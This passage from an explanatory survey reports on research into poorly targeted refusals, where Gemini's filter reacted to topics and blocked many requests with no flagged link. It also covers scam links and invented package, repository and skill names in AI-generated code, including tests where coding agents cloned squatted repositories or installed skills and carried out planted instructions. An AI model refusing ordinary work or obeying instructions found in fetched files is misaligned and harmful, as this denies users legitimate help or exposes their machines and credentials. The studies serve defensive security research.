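| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 40.2% | 12.9% | 22.3% | 22.3% |
| GPT-5 | 1.7% | 22.0% | 24.7% | 25.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 8.4% | 34.3% | 37.8% | 41.4% |
| Grok Code Fast 1 | 1.3% | 43.4% | 44.1% | 45.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.1% | 44.4% | 45.3% | 45.4% |
| Qwen3 Coder | 0.2% | 45.6% | 45.9% | 47.6% |
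| DeepSeek V3.1 | 0.9% | 47.3% | 47.9% | 49.1% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro's lead over GPT-5 came largely from refusals. On the shared requests, the difference between them was small enough to be chance. But refusals do not explain everything, since both models produced malicious programs about half as often as the bottom four models on those requests. Chen and colleagues could not find out why, because the developers have not published enough about how they trained these models. GPT-5 sometimes wrote prose when asked for code, which lowered its overall rate of malicious programs but does not explain its result on the shared requests.

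Gemini's refusals were also poorly targeted. Its filter stopped 51% of the requests that named a scam site and 37% of those that did not, so it seems to have reacted to the topic at least as much as to the site. If the refused requests would have led to malicious programs at the same 22% rate as the completed ones, more than three-quarters of the refusals blocked a program with no flagged link. That share would be lower if the refused requests were riskier than average, which they may well have been.

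Refusals also account for much of the improvement from web search. In another experiment, the researchers gave GPT-4o a search tool and told it to check whether the URLs in its code were safe and, if not, to return a short warning instead of code. Its malicious rate fell from 50.04% (689 programs) to 29.41% (405 programs). It returned the warning 208 times, while the number of programs with no flagged URL rose by only 76.

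The effect depended on the type of request. When the request named a scam site, clean programs fell slightly, from 175 to 166, so the whole improvement came from refusals. That may be the right outcome, since there is no safe way to use a scam service. For the other requests, clean programs rose from 513 to 598, which suggests that the model sometimes found a better link or left the bad one out.

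The experiment added the search tool and the safety instruction together, so it does not show how much each contributed. In many of the remaining failures, the search returned nothing or found pages that did not clearly identify the scam, and GPT-4o used the URL anyway. In others, the search found relevant evidence and GPT-4o still did not refuse.

### Whether the links came from training data

Because the main experiment allowed no web search, Chen and colleagues conclude that the models learned scam links in training. Their main evidence is how many malicious domains the models had in common. All four original models produced 2,029 of the same domains, nearly 60% of the average model's total. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, which come from different companies, shared 2,689. The companies gather their training text separately, but all draw on the public web.

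The models agreed much less on full URLs. Only 1,119 were common to all four, as would be expected if the models had learned a domain and generated the rest of the address.

The overlap may also have arisen because many requests named a service, even when they did not give its web address, and a model can compose a domain from a name it has just read. Four models given the same name could easily arrive at the same domain without any of them having seen it in training. In the paper's worked example, the flagged domain matched the service's name as it appeared in the request but differed from the scam URL the researchers had started from.

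Models probably both recall scam domains from their training text and compose them from names. Scammers publish so much that models have very likely absorbed some of it, but the study did not separate recalled domains from composed ones. Testing a model on scam services that appeared only after its training cutoff would help, because it could not have memorized those domains. The distinction matters to developers because removing scam pages from the training text would reduce recall but would not stop a model from composing addresses from names.

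### Readable clues and blocklists

The fourth premise, that the harm depends on who controls one string, is true of the link itself. But a scam often includes other evidence that a model could read, such as a demand for a private key. It is unclear whether models use this evidence.

*AI Shopping Agents Bought A Fake Deal 37% Of The Time* (Manic, 2026) describes a November 2026 test in which nine models went through 6,156 shopping runs that included an obviously fake deal. They bought it 37% of the time overall, but Claude Opus never did. So at least one recent model could act reliably on such clues, while others missed or ignored them. The test gives little evidence of how models would handle a convincing copy of a real shop, which is harder to detect.

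Chatbots that search the web seldom warn shoppers about risky sites. The company Podqi asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity where to buy products from about 151 brands and received 6,795 answers, according to Antipov (2026) in *ChatGPT, Gemini и Perplexity отправляют покупателей в поддельные магазины*. Landymore (2026), in *AI Chatbots Won't Stop Recommending Scam Websites to People Trying to Shop*, reports that risky sites appeared in 15% of Perplexity's answers, 8% of ChatGPT's and 4% of Gemini's. These included sites that impersonated real retailers and sites that sold knockoffs. Of the answers that showed a risky site, 57% recommended it, 34% showed it without comment and 9% warned the shopper against it.

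These tests are more recent than those in Chen and colleagues' *Scam2Prompt*, but they covered shops that a model found or was shown, while *Scam2Prompt* mainly tested links that models wrote without searching. The newer tests also did not cover separate guardrails, so the detection rates above still come from programs written by 2025 models.

A blocklist, which is a list of identifiers already known to be harmful, can catch a scam link in an innocent sentence because it doesn't depend on the sentence's meaning. Chen and colleagues call checking generated URLs against such services the necessary solution, and they knew of no major model that did so when they wrote. But their study can't show how well this would work, because it counted a link as malicious only if one of the three detectors flagged it. Together, those detectors would catch every case in the study by definition.

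The study shows how much coverage differs between lists. For requests that named no scam site, the seven newer models produced 1,853 malicious domains. Only 748 were in the two databases the researchers started from, so a product relying on those two alone would have missed about 60% of what the detectors flagged. Chen and colleagues reported new finds to MetaMask, which has added 62 of them to its list. Scam databases often require a site to be live before listing it, which leaves out domains that are temporarily inactive.

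Even an incomplete blocklist would stop some of the bad links that chatbots now give out. ESET New Zealand's *Kiwis Warned as AI Search Results Direct Users to Scam Sites* (2026) reports that ChatGPT's search results led users to fake shops, cryptocurrency scams and imitation login pages that were already classified as unsafe. ESET sells security software, and its press release doesn't give the rate of such links. If its account is right, the information needed to block these sites existed before the links reached users, but nobody had used it.

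## Invented package names and the people who register them

Unlike a scam link, which a criminal already controls, an invented package name belongs to nobody when the model writes it, and trying to install it produces only an error message. It becomes dangerous when somebody registers the name before the next person tries to install it. According to Gooding (2025), in *The Rise of Slopsquatting*, Seth Larson of the Python Software Foundation coined the word "slopsquatting" for this, from "slop", slang for careless AI output.

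### From an invented name to an installed package

Later studies take their threat model from *We Have a Package for You!* (Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues, 2024), which the USENIX Security conference published in 2025. The attacker has no access to the model or the victim's computer and only publishes a malicious package under a name that a model tends to invent. Later, a developer asks the model for code, and the answer includes that name. The developer or an agent runs the install command, and the package manager downloads the attacker's package.

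A developer who installs the package, notices that it does nothing useful and deletes it a minute later may already have lost data. npm runs a package's setup scripts during installation, as the security company Koi Security explains in a report on one group of malicious packages.

The attack depends on models inventing the same package names repeatedly, because attackers must register a name before a model suggests it again. Researchers have therefore measured how often models invent names and how often the same names recur.

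### The first large measurement

Spracklen and colleagues tested 16 models available in early 2024, three from OpenAI and 13 open-source. About half of the requests were popular questions from Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers. A language model wrote the other half from descriptions of frequently downloaded packages. The models produced 576,000 samples of Python and JavaScript code.

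Code does not always show which packages it needs, and install commands appeared in only 7% of the output, so the researchers also asked each model to list the necessary packages, once from the finished code and once from the original request. They compared the answers with the full lists of PyPI and npm names from January 2024 and counted every name missing from those lists as invented.

The models named 2.23 million packages, of which 19.7% did not exist, and the invented ones included 205,474 distinct names. OpenAI's models invented 5.2% of their packages on average, and the open-source models 21.7%. GPT-4 Turbo had the lowest rate, at 3.59%. Spracklen and colleagues call their figures a lower bound because squatters could already have registered some invented names by January 2024, and those would have counted as real. But most of the names came from direct questions about packages, and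 someone who only copied the code would have seen fewer of them.

To measure repetition, the researchers took 500 requests that had led to an invented name and ran each one ten more times. The same name came back in all ten runs for 43% of the requests and in none of them for 39%. It came back more than once for 58% and exactly once for only about 3%. So a model tends to either repeat an invented name every time or never produce it again. The test repeated requests word for word, but two developers with the same problem would phrase it differently, so the chance that both get the same invented name is probably lower than 43%.

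Models still invented package names when their settings made output less random. Limiting them to their most likely tokens slightly raised the rate of invented names, so an invented name is often the model's most probable answer. Very random settings raised the rate much more, and at the most random settings the open-source models named more invented packages than real ones.

Some models could have caught many of these errors. When the researchers showed four models a mix of real and invented names and asked whether each was a valid Python package, three were right more than 75% of the time, including GPT-4 Turbo at about 90%. The fourth, CodeLlama, classified almost every name as valid. The three models' accuracy fits the evidence that models have internal signals of whether a name is familiar, but a model that can judge a name when asked does not necessarily do so while writing code.

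Few of the names were simple misspellings, as only 13.4% of the distinct Python names were within one or two characters of a real package. npm refuses new names that are too similar to existing ones, according to Durnas's *What is Slopsquatting?*, a guide from the security company Aikido. Such a rule, designed to stop typosquatting, would let most invented names through.

### Five newer models

In April 2026, Churilov gave the same requests to five newer models and collected 199,840 answers. Churilov took package names from install commands and from import statements, which are the lines of code that load a package, and did not ask the models for lists.

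| Model | Python mentions invented | JavaScript mentions invented | All mentions invented | Answers with an invented name | Refused or gave no usable code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4.38% | 2.04% | 3.63% | 2.34% | 1.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.13% | 1.67% | 4.09% | 2.75% | 18.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.64% | 2.74% | 4.77% | 3.39% | 8.1% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 5.51% | 2.93% | 4.80% | 2.66% | 2.0% |
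| GPT-5.4-mini | 5.95% | 2.67% | 5.02% | 2.15% | 31.5% |

The range of 3.63% to 5.02% is close to the results for OpenAI's models in the 2024 test. DeepSeek V3.2, whose weights anyone can download, did about as well as the commercial models, so the large gap between open and closed models has disappeared at this level. The comparison with 2024 is approximate because the two studies collected names differently.

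GPT-5.4-mini invented a larger share of the packages it mentioned than any other model tested, but it had the lowest share of answers containing an invented name, because it gave no usable code for nearly a third of the requests. Among its answers with code, about 3.1% had an invented name, a higher rate than Haiku's or DeepSeek's. Churilov ran it at its lowest reasoning setting to save money, which may also have affected its results.

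Small open models still do much worse. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) tested eight models. One of them, a DeepSeek model with 1.3 billion parameters, invented 35.6% of the Python packages and 30.0% of the JavaScript packages it named. This appears to be the same model that had the lowest rate among open-source models in Spracklen and colleagues' test, at 13.63%. How researchers choose requests and count invented packages can evidently more than double a model's rate.

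Raj and Sahu (2026), in *Names Can Hurt*, tested models that run on a user's own computer. The rate of invented package names was between 0% and 10% on routine coding requests and between 40% and 73% on requests meant to provoke invented names. Churilov's results vary less, but all five models also had higher rates on the model-written requests than on the Stack Overflow questions.

Every model in Churilov's study invented package names more often in Python than in JavaScript, whereas Spracklen and colleagues had found the opposite (15.8% for Python and 21.3% for JavaScript). Churilov suggests that Python's less uniform naming gives a model more ways to form a plausible wrong name. Part of the gap could also be a counting error related to how Python code refers to packages.

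None of these rates applies to agents that look up packages before naming them. The models Churilov tested had no search tools, and their developers have since released newer models. The requests had also been public since January 2025, so the models may have been trained on some of them, which would make the rates better than they would be on unseen requests.

### Why the published figures fell

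Earlier versions of Churilov's paper reported rates of 4.62% to 6.10% and 127 names that all five models invented. Version 4, from November 2026, lowers these to 3.63% to 5.02% and 104 names. It uses the same model answers from April and changes only the method for deciding which names were invented.

The first problem was that Churilov had compared names with saved package lists older than the models' answers, so a package added in between counted as invented. Version 4 looks up every name in the live registries. It counts a name as absent only if two different lookups both fail to find it, in two rounds at least 12 hours apart. If a package does exist, version 4 counts its name as invented only if the package was created after the model's answer, meaning that someone registered the name later.

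The second problem was larger. A Python package can have one name in the registry and another in code. Raj and Sahu mention the image library OpenCV, which people install as opencv-python but import under a much shorter name. A program that imports the short name is correct, but a count that treats every import as a package name will record it as a hallucination. Version 4 removes such names from the count if a public table of import names links them to a real package. It still counts any name that a model also put in an install command, because that command would fetch whatever somebody had registered under that name.

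For Claude Haiku 4.5, the number of invented mentions fell from 1,394 to 1,098. Of the 296 removed, 189 were import names of real packages, 51 were names of packages that had existed all along, and 44 were strings that no registry would accept as a name, such as those containing spaces.

The table covers about 1,157 import names, so some less common ones are probably still counted as hallucinations. This inflates only the Python figures, because JavaScript code normally imports a package under its registered name. The gap between the languages, 2.3 to 3.5 percentage points, may be too wide for these miscounted names to explain fully, but nobody has measured how much of it they explain.

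Correct import names can also cause harm. If a program stops because a module is missing, a developer may try to install a package under the name in the error message. For OpenCV that would be the wrong name, and the developer would download whatever its owner had published there. The model made no mistake in this case, so it shouldn't be counted as a hallucination.

News reports have spread the old figures. *幽靈依賴* (張, 2026), a Taiwanese article published in October, a month before the correction, gives the range of 4.62% to 6.10% and the 127 names. It adds that attackers could still register 53 of them. Version 4 does not update the 53, which combined 12 npm names with 41 PyPI names. PyPI's security team had described the 41 as open without saying which they were, so Churilov could not work out how many of them are on the corrected list.

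### Names that all five models invent

The 104 shared names are a small part of the 2,282 distinct names that the five models invented, but they account for 2,699 of the 6,363 invented mentions, or about 42%. In 2024, by contrast, 81% of the distinct invented names each came from only one of the 16 models. A squatter who registered one of the 104 shared names could reach users of models from four companies.

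Some of the 104 names are unavailable. Four of the 16 npm names are in a scope that belongs to the organization behind Ember, a tool for building websites, so outsiders cannot publish packages with those names. PyPI blocks some of the other 88.

Churilov suggests two reasons why different companies' models agree on a name that doesn't exist. Tutorials and forum posts may call a package by an informal name, and the companies all train on much the same public text. Models may also apply a real naming convention to packages that don't follow it. In either case, one company could train its model to stop making the error, but other companies' models would still make it.

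### Invented names in Rust

Packages for the programming language Rust are called crates. Zheng, Guan and Liu (2026), in *When LLMs Invent Rust Crates*, gave 2,794 Rust tasks to six models, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Opus. The models' code referred to crates 48,494 times, and 10,779 of these references, or 22.23%, matched no known crate. Gemini had the lowest rate, at 16.18%, and Claude the highest, at 26.90%.

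These rates measure something different from the Python and JavaScript rates, which look far better. In Rust, the developer has to list a crate in a separate file called Cargo.toml before it is downloaded, and the study did not examine such files. A wrong reference in the source code alone normally just stops the program from compiling. It becomes a security problem only if the developer, or an agent trying to repair the error, then adds a crate by that name.

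Nearly half of the wrong references (45.47%) were names of real modules, which are sections inside a crate. For example, the model treated part of Rust's standard library as a separate package. These module names are similar to the import names that Churilov removed. If Zheng and colleagues had also removed modules, their rate would have been roughly 12%.

Within the three open-source model families they tested, larger models did no better than smaller ones, and changing the randomness setting made little difference. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses* seems to contradict the finding on size, reporting that the share of invented names was 16 to 21 percentage points lower for larger models than for smaller ones in the same family. Its DeepSeek figures suggest that the two studies mostly agree about Rust, though. Going from 1.3 to 6.7 billion parameters cut the share from 35.6% to 12.6% in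 Python, but only from 49.1% to 44.8% in Rust. Zheng and colleagues suspect that models were trained on too little Rust code for extra size to help much.

### How many invented names people registered

An invented package name can harm someone only after somebody registers it. Churilov checked the registries again in November 2026, about six months after the models gave their answers. By then, people had registered 25 of the 2,282 invented names, or 1.1%.

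At least one of the 25 contained malware, and npm had replaced it with an empty placeholder. Another was empty, and its publisher said they were reserving the name. Churilov listed the contents of a third package's archive without running it and found no code. The other 22 contained files that Churilov did not inspect, so between one and 23 of the 25 could be attacks.

Churilov separately counts at least 23 names that the models suggested and that had hosted malware in the past. Registries had already removed the malicious packages. Thirteen of the names are on npm, where a placeholder now occupies each one. When the security company Socket reviewed Churilov's list, it classed a placeholder of this kind as not exploitable. The other ten were on PyPI, and Churilov does not say whether anyone could register them again. Attackers may have chosen the 23 names because models invent them, or the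 models may have picked them up from text about the packages. People and models may also have come up with the same names independently because they are plausible.

The 1.1% also has no baseline. PyPI and npm together hold about five million names and keep growing, and ordinary developers also choose plausible names. To find out whether model output attracts registrations, a study would have to follow a set of equally plausible names that no model had suggested. Churilov's study compared invented names only with each other.

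The figure also counts names and doesn't measure how many people installed them. A single squatted name that models suggest often could do more damage than two dozen obscure ones. Even a low rate of squatting matters to anyone who treats the registry as a list of good names, including developers who train models to avoid names missing from it, because a bad name passes that check once a squatter registers it.

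### What the accidental publication could not detect

The registration count resulted from a leak. Churilov had meant to share the list of names common to all five models only with PyPI's security team and Socket, and sent it to them on April 29, 2026. The next day, Churilov accidentally uploaded the list to a public code repository, where it remained until November. Early versions of the paper had also printed a few of the names. Churilov then used the leak to test whether publishing invented names leads people to register them.

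People registered one of the 104 names that became public (1.0%) and 24 of the 2,178 that never did (1.1%). Names that all five models invent may attract more interest whether or not they are published, so the main test compared the published names with unpublished names that exactly four of the five models had invented. After matching for length and frequency, people had registered none of the 87 published names and two of the 101 unpublished ones.

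The result rules out a rush to register the published names, but not a moderate effect. With groups of this size, the study had an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if publication had raised the share of names registered from 1% to about 10.5%. If publication had doubled the rate from 1% to 2%, there would have been a 17% chance of seeing no registrations among 87 names, and one or two would have been indistinguishable from chance.

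The list may have had few readers. Churilov knows of 20 downloads of an archived copy and one public copy of the repository. The outcome is therefore weak evidence of what would happen if a widely read article printed such a list, or if someone offered it to people who already distribute malware.

### Why a registered name may not be an attack

A package whose name a model appears to have invented may have been registered innocently. Schipper (2026), in *Slopsquatting*, looked up four names that an August 2026 paper had given as examples of model inventions, and all four existed. One was tabula, which a model may recommend to a developer who wants to extract tables from PDF files and probably needs tabula-py. The tabula package formats text tables and had its last release in 2012, a decade before ChatGPT.

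In October 2025, Koi Security reported a group of 126 npm packages, which it named PhantomRaven, that had been downloaded more than 86,000 times. The packages looked empty but fetched hidden code from an outside server during installation. Koi said that this code stole developers' credentials and that the package names exploited model hallucinations. It gave examples of names that a model might suggest, but reported no test in which a model suggested them.

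Misal and Raj (2026), in *The Return of PhantomRaven*, found 88 more packages with almost identical hidden code. The code gathered email addresses and details of the computer, but according to the article, no passwords or keys appear to have been taken. The packages' author then contacted the researchers, denied any malicious intent and said the aim was to show companies that they were vulnerable. Misal and Raj softened their wording in response, but noted that the author had used more than 50 throwaway accounts and had told nobody that the packages were research. They call the naming strategy slopsquatting, but describe some of the names as a bet that developers would type an incomplete name, a mistake people can make without AI.

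In another case, an attacker flooded npm with malicious packages in August 2026. Sonatype's *'Flooding Dropper' Campaign Hits npm With Nearly 850 Malicious Packages* (2026) describes names that the attacker seems to have generated automatically by combining a few favorite terms with other words. It offers no evidence that any model had suggested them. A French news report, Loupia's *Près de 800 paquets npm malveillants exploitent les hallucinations des IA* (2026), nevertheless presented the campaign as exploiting AI hallucinations.

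To show that slopsquatting harmed someone, a report would need evidence that models produced the name before the attacker registered it, and that a victim installed the package because of a model's answer. None of these reports provides both. Durnas thinks slopsquatting is already happening but acknowledges that Aikido cannot prove what attackers intended when they chose their package names. One malicious package that Aikido suspects is a case of slopsquatting was still getting 233 downloads a week when Durnas wrote, but these could have come from AI suggestions, other packages that depend on it, or old documentation.

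### Defensive registrations and react-codeshift

Some of the best evidence that people install invented packages comes from researchers who registered the names. In early 2024, Bar Lanyado of Lasso Security noticed that models kept recommending a Python package that did not exist, and uploaded an empty one under that name. Durnas reports that it had more than 30,000 downloads in three months. Alibaba had copied the incorrect install command into the instructions for one of its public projects, so people could install the package without asking a model.

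The react-codeshift case also involved copied instructions. Charlie Eriksen, a researcher at Aikido, describes it in *Agent Skills Are Spreading Hallucinated npx Commands* (Eriksen, 2026). In October 2025, somebody added 47 AI-written skill files to a public code repository. A skill file gives an agent instructions for a particular kind of task. At least two of these files included an instruction to run react-codeshift with npx, a tool that downloads an npm package and runs it immediately. The package did not exist. Eriksen concludes that a model had blended the names of two real tools for updating old code, jscodeshift and react-codemod.

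Other people copied the repository, mostly without changing it, and one translated the file into Japanese. By January 14, 2026, when Eriksen registered the name with a harmless placeholder, 237 repositories mentioned it. 張's article reports that 237 repositories automatically downloaded the package, but Eriksen's number is for repositories that contained the name in their text.

The package had few downloads, and nobody was harmed. About 74 came on the first day, which Eriksen attributes to the automatic scanners and mirrors that fetch every new package, and 12 more came over the next five days. Downloads of other unused names that Eriksen has claimed dropped to zero after the first day, so something was probably still requesting this one. Eriksen believes it was agents following the skill files. That is likely, given what the files are for, but a download count doesn't show whether an agent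 ran the command or a person pasted it in.

In the usual threat model, the attack works only if a model invents the same name again. Here, one invention was enough because the error was saved in a file. Any agent that read the file could act on it, even if its own model would never have made the mistake. Lower hallucination rates in newer models don't correct instructions already in circulation. Attackers can also write such instructions themselves to promote their own packages.

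People also write instructions that name unregistered packages. In *npx Confusion*, Eriksen describes following the official instructions for MikroORM, a database tool, in July 2025 and getting an error because they named a package that did not exist. If a stranger had registered the name, npx would have prompted Eriksen to install the package, and Eriksen admits that the answer would have been yes.

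## Coding agents that fetch the wrong repository

Eriksen would at least have seen the package's name before agreeing to install it. But when a user asks a coding agent for a project, the agent fills in the address, and the download can finish before anyone reads that address.

Coding agents often download projects from GitHub, which keeps each project in a repository. A repository's address has the form `github.com/<owner>/<repository>`, and different owners can use the same repository name. Users who ask an agent to clone a project (download a full copy) usually give only its name, so the agent has to supply the owner.

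If the agent names an account that doesn't exist, the download fails, but anyone can open an account under that name and put a repository in it. If the account exists but has no repository by that name, the download also fails, and only the account's holder can create one. If both exist, the agent downloads a stranger's code and gets no error.

Spira and colleagues use the term HalluSquatting for registering the repositories and other resources that models predictably invent. Slopsquatting relies on the code in a package, but in HalluSquatting the attacker can also put instructions for the agent in the repository's files. An agent that follows them may run the attacker's program with the user's permissions.

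### New projects and old ones

Spira and colleagues first tested six models without web search or other tools: Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5. For each of 15 projects, they gave each model the project's name but not its owner, and asked 100 times for a command to clone it. Ten of the projects dated from 2025 and had appeared on GitHub's trending list. The other five dated from 2013 to 2018.

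The models named the wrong owner in 92.4% of queries about the new repositories and in 0.9% of queries about the old ones. In 53 of the 60 pairings of a model with a new repository, the model never named the right owner.

The researchers attribute this gap to the training cutoff, the date at which a model's training text ends. An owner's name is close to arbitrary, so a model that never saw it can usually only guess. The exceptions fit this explanation fairly well. Claude Opus 4.5 was right every time about two of the ten new repositories, and these were the oldest, from January and February 2025.

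But the old repositories were also much more famous. Each had more than 180,000 stars (GitHub's version of likes), while none of the new ones had more than about 51,000. Models would probably do worse than 0.9% on an old project that few people had written about, so age can't explain the whole gap.

Newer models may well have learned who owns the popular projects of 2025. But they also have training cutoffs, so without a search they are likely to make the same mistake about projects that are trending now.

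In 27% of the queries about new repositories, the model named a nonexistent account that anyone could have registered. This share ranged from 2.8% to 58% depending on the project. In many of its other wrong answers, the model named an account that someone already held, so a wrong owner does not always give an attacker an opening.

### What a web search changed

Most coding agents can look up a repository's owner before they download anything. Spira and colleagues tested how much this helps in Cursor CLI, a coding agent that runs in a terminal. They used three models, five new repositories and nine ways of wording the request. Of 1,500 runs, 1,381 produced a usable address.

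| | Right repository | Wrong repository |
|---|---|---|
| Agent searched the web first | 877 (93.4%) | 62 (6.6%) |
| Agent did not search | 4 (0.9%) | 438 (99.1%) |

The agents chose whether to search instead of being assigned at random, and an agent that chooses to search may also read the results more carefully than one that is forced to. A product that made every agent search might therefore get somewhat less than 93.4% right. This difference in care is a much less plausible explanation for the bottom row, because the tests without tools had already shown that models seldom know the owners of new projects.

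One project appears to account for most of the 62 errors that followed a search. Its name resembled those of other projects, and the search results did not make clear which one the user meant. All three models chose the wrong repository for this project about half the time, even with the wording that otherwise worked best.

Search results can also lead to impostors. *Fake Claude Code Installers Spread Through Google Ads* (Laurente-Ticong, 2026) describes attackers who used search ads to send Mac users to fake pages for Anthropic's coding agent. The pages contained instructions to run the attackers' commands. The attackers targeted people, but an agent that trusted the same pages could also run the commands.

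### Differences between models, products and wordings

Whether an agent searched depended heavily on the model. With a direct order to clone each of the ten new repositories, Spira and colleagues got these results in Cursor CLI:

| Model | Runs with a search | Wrong repository, among usable answers |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 | 59% to 99% | 1.5% to 8% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 73% | 0% |
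| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 31% | 71.5% |

Sonnet was right every time it searched and wrong every time it did not. Opus skipped the search in about a quarter of its 200 runs but made no errors in its 155 usable answers. It could name some of the repository owners from training, and the other 45 runs gave no usable address.

Google's Gemini CLI did much worse. It searched in about 15% of 500 runs and found the right repository in about 11%, always after a search. In 26% of runs it tried to clone from an account that anyone could have registered, and in 43% it gave no usable address. Spira and colleagues conclude that the application is the critical variable, but this comparison does not separate the application's effect from the model's, because Gemini CLI ran Gemini 2.5 Flash, which is older than the Gemini models in Cursor CLI.

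A cleaner comparison is between two versions of Cursor CLI that both ran Gemini 3 Flash. The researchers ran each version 20 times per wording on a single project. The January 2026 version searched in 5% to 15% of runs and never produced the right address. The April version searched in 95% of runs after a direct order, and only about 6% of its answers were wrong. So a product update can remove most of these errors without a new model. But when the user asked the April version to print the command instead of running it, it searched in 10% of runs and was wrong in 90%.

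Wording affected the models in different ways. These are averages over five projects, with 100 runs behind each pair of figures:

| Type of request | Gemini 3 Flash: searched | Gemini 3 Flash: wrong | Claude Sonnet 4.5: searched | Claude Sonnet 4.5: wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct order to clone | 99% | 12% | 21% | 79% |
| Statement that the user needs to clone | 95% | 13% | 53% | 49% |
| Request to print the command | 2% | 98% | 49% | 50% |

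GPT-5.2 behaved much like Gemini. Questions about a project's address were the safest requests, and on most projects all three models answered them almost without error. The direct order that made Gemini search nearly every time usually made Sonnet skip the search. A user could not have guessed any of this, since both replies would have presented the address with equal confidence.

### From a wrong download to a running program

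Spira and colleagues also tested whether a wrong guess could lead an agent to obey an attacker. They picked one project for which most models invented the same nonexistent owner, opened an account under that name and uploaded a copy of the real project. They added test instructions only to the copies on their own machines, so a stranger who reached the account by mistake would have received working, harmless code.

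They ran 20 trials in each setting, using six coding tools: Cursor, Cursor CLI, Gemini CLI, Windsurf, GitHub Copilot Chat and Cline. Depending on the setting, the tool downloaded the stand-in in seven to 20 of the trials. It both downloaded the stand-in and carried out the planted instructions in 20% to 65% of them. Some tools read the new files immediately, others only after the user asked an ordinary follow-up question.

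These samples are too small to rank the tools. Seven successes in 20 trials are compatible with a true rate from about 15% to 59%. The researchers also chose the project because models got its owner wrong very consistently, so the rates do not apply to an average download. Because the public copy was harmless, the tests could not show whether GitHub would have detected and removed a malicious one. The study reports no case of a criminal using the method.

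### Invented agent skills

Agents also download skills, the instruction files that spread the react-codeshift error. According to *Beyond Maliciousness* (2026), a study of what skills can do, an installed skill works inside the agent's session, with access to the same files, network and credentials. A skill from the wrong publisher can therefore do a lot of damage.

Spira and colleagues tested OpenClaw, a personal assistant that users run on their own machines, with 14 skills from its marketplace, ClawHub. They asked it for each skill ten times, using the name ClawHub displays. In 127 of the 140 trials, OpenClaw chose a name nobody had registered before the study. The researchers had selected skills whose names seemed likely to cause trouble, so the result does not estimate the rate for skills in general.

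The user had supplied the name and the assistant changed it, so a training cutoff does not fully explain these errors. The researchers traced part of the problem to ClawHub's installation guide for assistants. When they gave six chat models this guide and asked about one popular skill, the models produced the same wrong name in 48 of 60 trials. After the researchers reworded the guide, the number fell to 17 of 60. Claude Opus 4.6 was the exception, making the mistake in all ten of its trials with each version.

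In tests of the full attack, OpenClaw and two related assistants installed the stand-in skill and carried out its planted instructions in 40% to 100% of the ten trials run for each setting. The rate was lowest with OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Codex, which read the skill's scripts first and sometimes refused to run them.

In those tests the user knew which skill to ask for. *Skills That Don't Exist* (Yuan, Guo and colleagues, 2026) studied what happens when the user describes a need and the model recommends a skill. The researchers gave each of 12 setups, eight of them agents, 5,000 questions from developer forums and 10,000 requests written from the descriptions of real skills. Depending on the setup, between 6.5% and 62.0% of the distinct names recommended matched no skill the researchers could find in the registries or on GitHub. These percentages count each name once, however often a model gave it,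 so they are not comparable with the rates for repositories.

All but one of the 12 setups had web search and instructions to use it, yet Claude Sonnet 4.6 still invented 49.4% of its distinct skill names. Yuan and colleagues did not run the same models without search, so search may have helped a little, but it did not solve the problem, which it nearly did for repositories. This is probably because a search for a GitHub project can lead to the project's own page, whose address includes the owner, while a search for a plausible skill name brings up pages about the task the name describes. Those pages show that the phrase makes sense, but not that a registry has a skill by that name.

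Looking up real skills worked much better. For each request, the researchers searched an index of existing skills, gave the model the ten closest names and told it to recommend nothing else. Across four open models, the average share of invented names fell from 40.8% to 3.2%. But even with the index, no model named the right skill for more than 16% of the requests known to have one. The two weakest models named the right skill more often than before, while the two strongest did so less often.

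When Yuan and colleagues asked seven models to tell real skill names from invented ones from memory, the models' average accuracy across the two groups was 51%, barely better than the 50% expected from guessing. Three of the four models that Spracklen and colleagues tested on package names did far better, probably because skills are so new. Anthropic published the standard for skills in December 2025, after the training cutoff of most of the models Yuan and colleagues tested.

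### How the vendors responded

Spira and colleagues reported their findings to the companies before publication and printed the replies, which date from February to May 2026. Several companies said the problem was outside the scope of their security programs. GitHub said that creating repositories under available names is expected behavior. Cursor said its program excludes attacks that rely on an AI following untrusted instructions, and OpenAI and Anthropic said theirs exclude problems with what models write. OpenClaw said that a user who installs a skill has chosen to trust it.

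Others did not rule out changes. Google filed a bug with the product team, which would decide whether a fix was needed. Cline said it would consider adding warnings. ClawHub agreed that names that models alter or invent are a supply-chain risk, but said its scans would block malicious releases. It was considering reserving high-risk names and making assistants look up a skill's details before installing it.

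The researchers recommend that agents always search before they fetch. They also suggest that platforms stop different owners from using the same repository name. That would work poorly on GitHub, where people routinely keep copies of each other's projects under the original name. It also would not end squatting, because PyPI names are already unique and people still register the ones that models invent.

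Staff at the ClawHub marketplace review disputed names on request, according to OpenClaw's *Org and Namespace Claims*. OpenClaw's *API and trust* gives a command for inspecting a skill that takes only the skill's name, while OpenClaw's *HTTP API* gives a form that also includes the owner. Including the owner shows which publisher's skill is meant, but on GitHub the owner was the part that models got wrong, so an agent would still have to look it up.

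## Wrong and invented web addresses

Every repository address on GitHub begins with the same domain, so a coding agent has to fill in only the owner. When a customer asks a chatbot for a bank's login page, the model has to supply the domain too. It can invent one that nobody has registered or give one that belongs to someone other than the bank. If it searches the web, it can also pass on a phishing page, which imitates the bank's page to steal passwords.

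All three answers look like ordinary help, so a filter that judges meaning will usually miss them. Simple checks on the link do better, but each has gaps:

| The model's error | Existence check | Blocklist | Using only links found by search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invents an unregistered domain | Catches it until somebody registers the domain | Misses it | Catches it |
| Names someone else's domain | Misses it | Misses it if the site is legitimate | Catches it only if the search finds the right site |
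| Repeats a phishing page from a search | Misses it | Catches it if somebody has reported the page | Misses it |

A fourth, milder error is to name the bank's real domain but invent a page on it. The customer then gets an error message, and a stranger normally can't put anything at that address.

### Login pages named from memory

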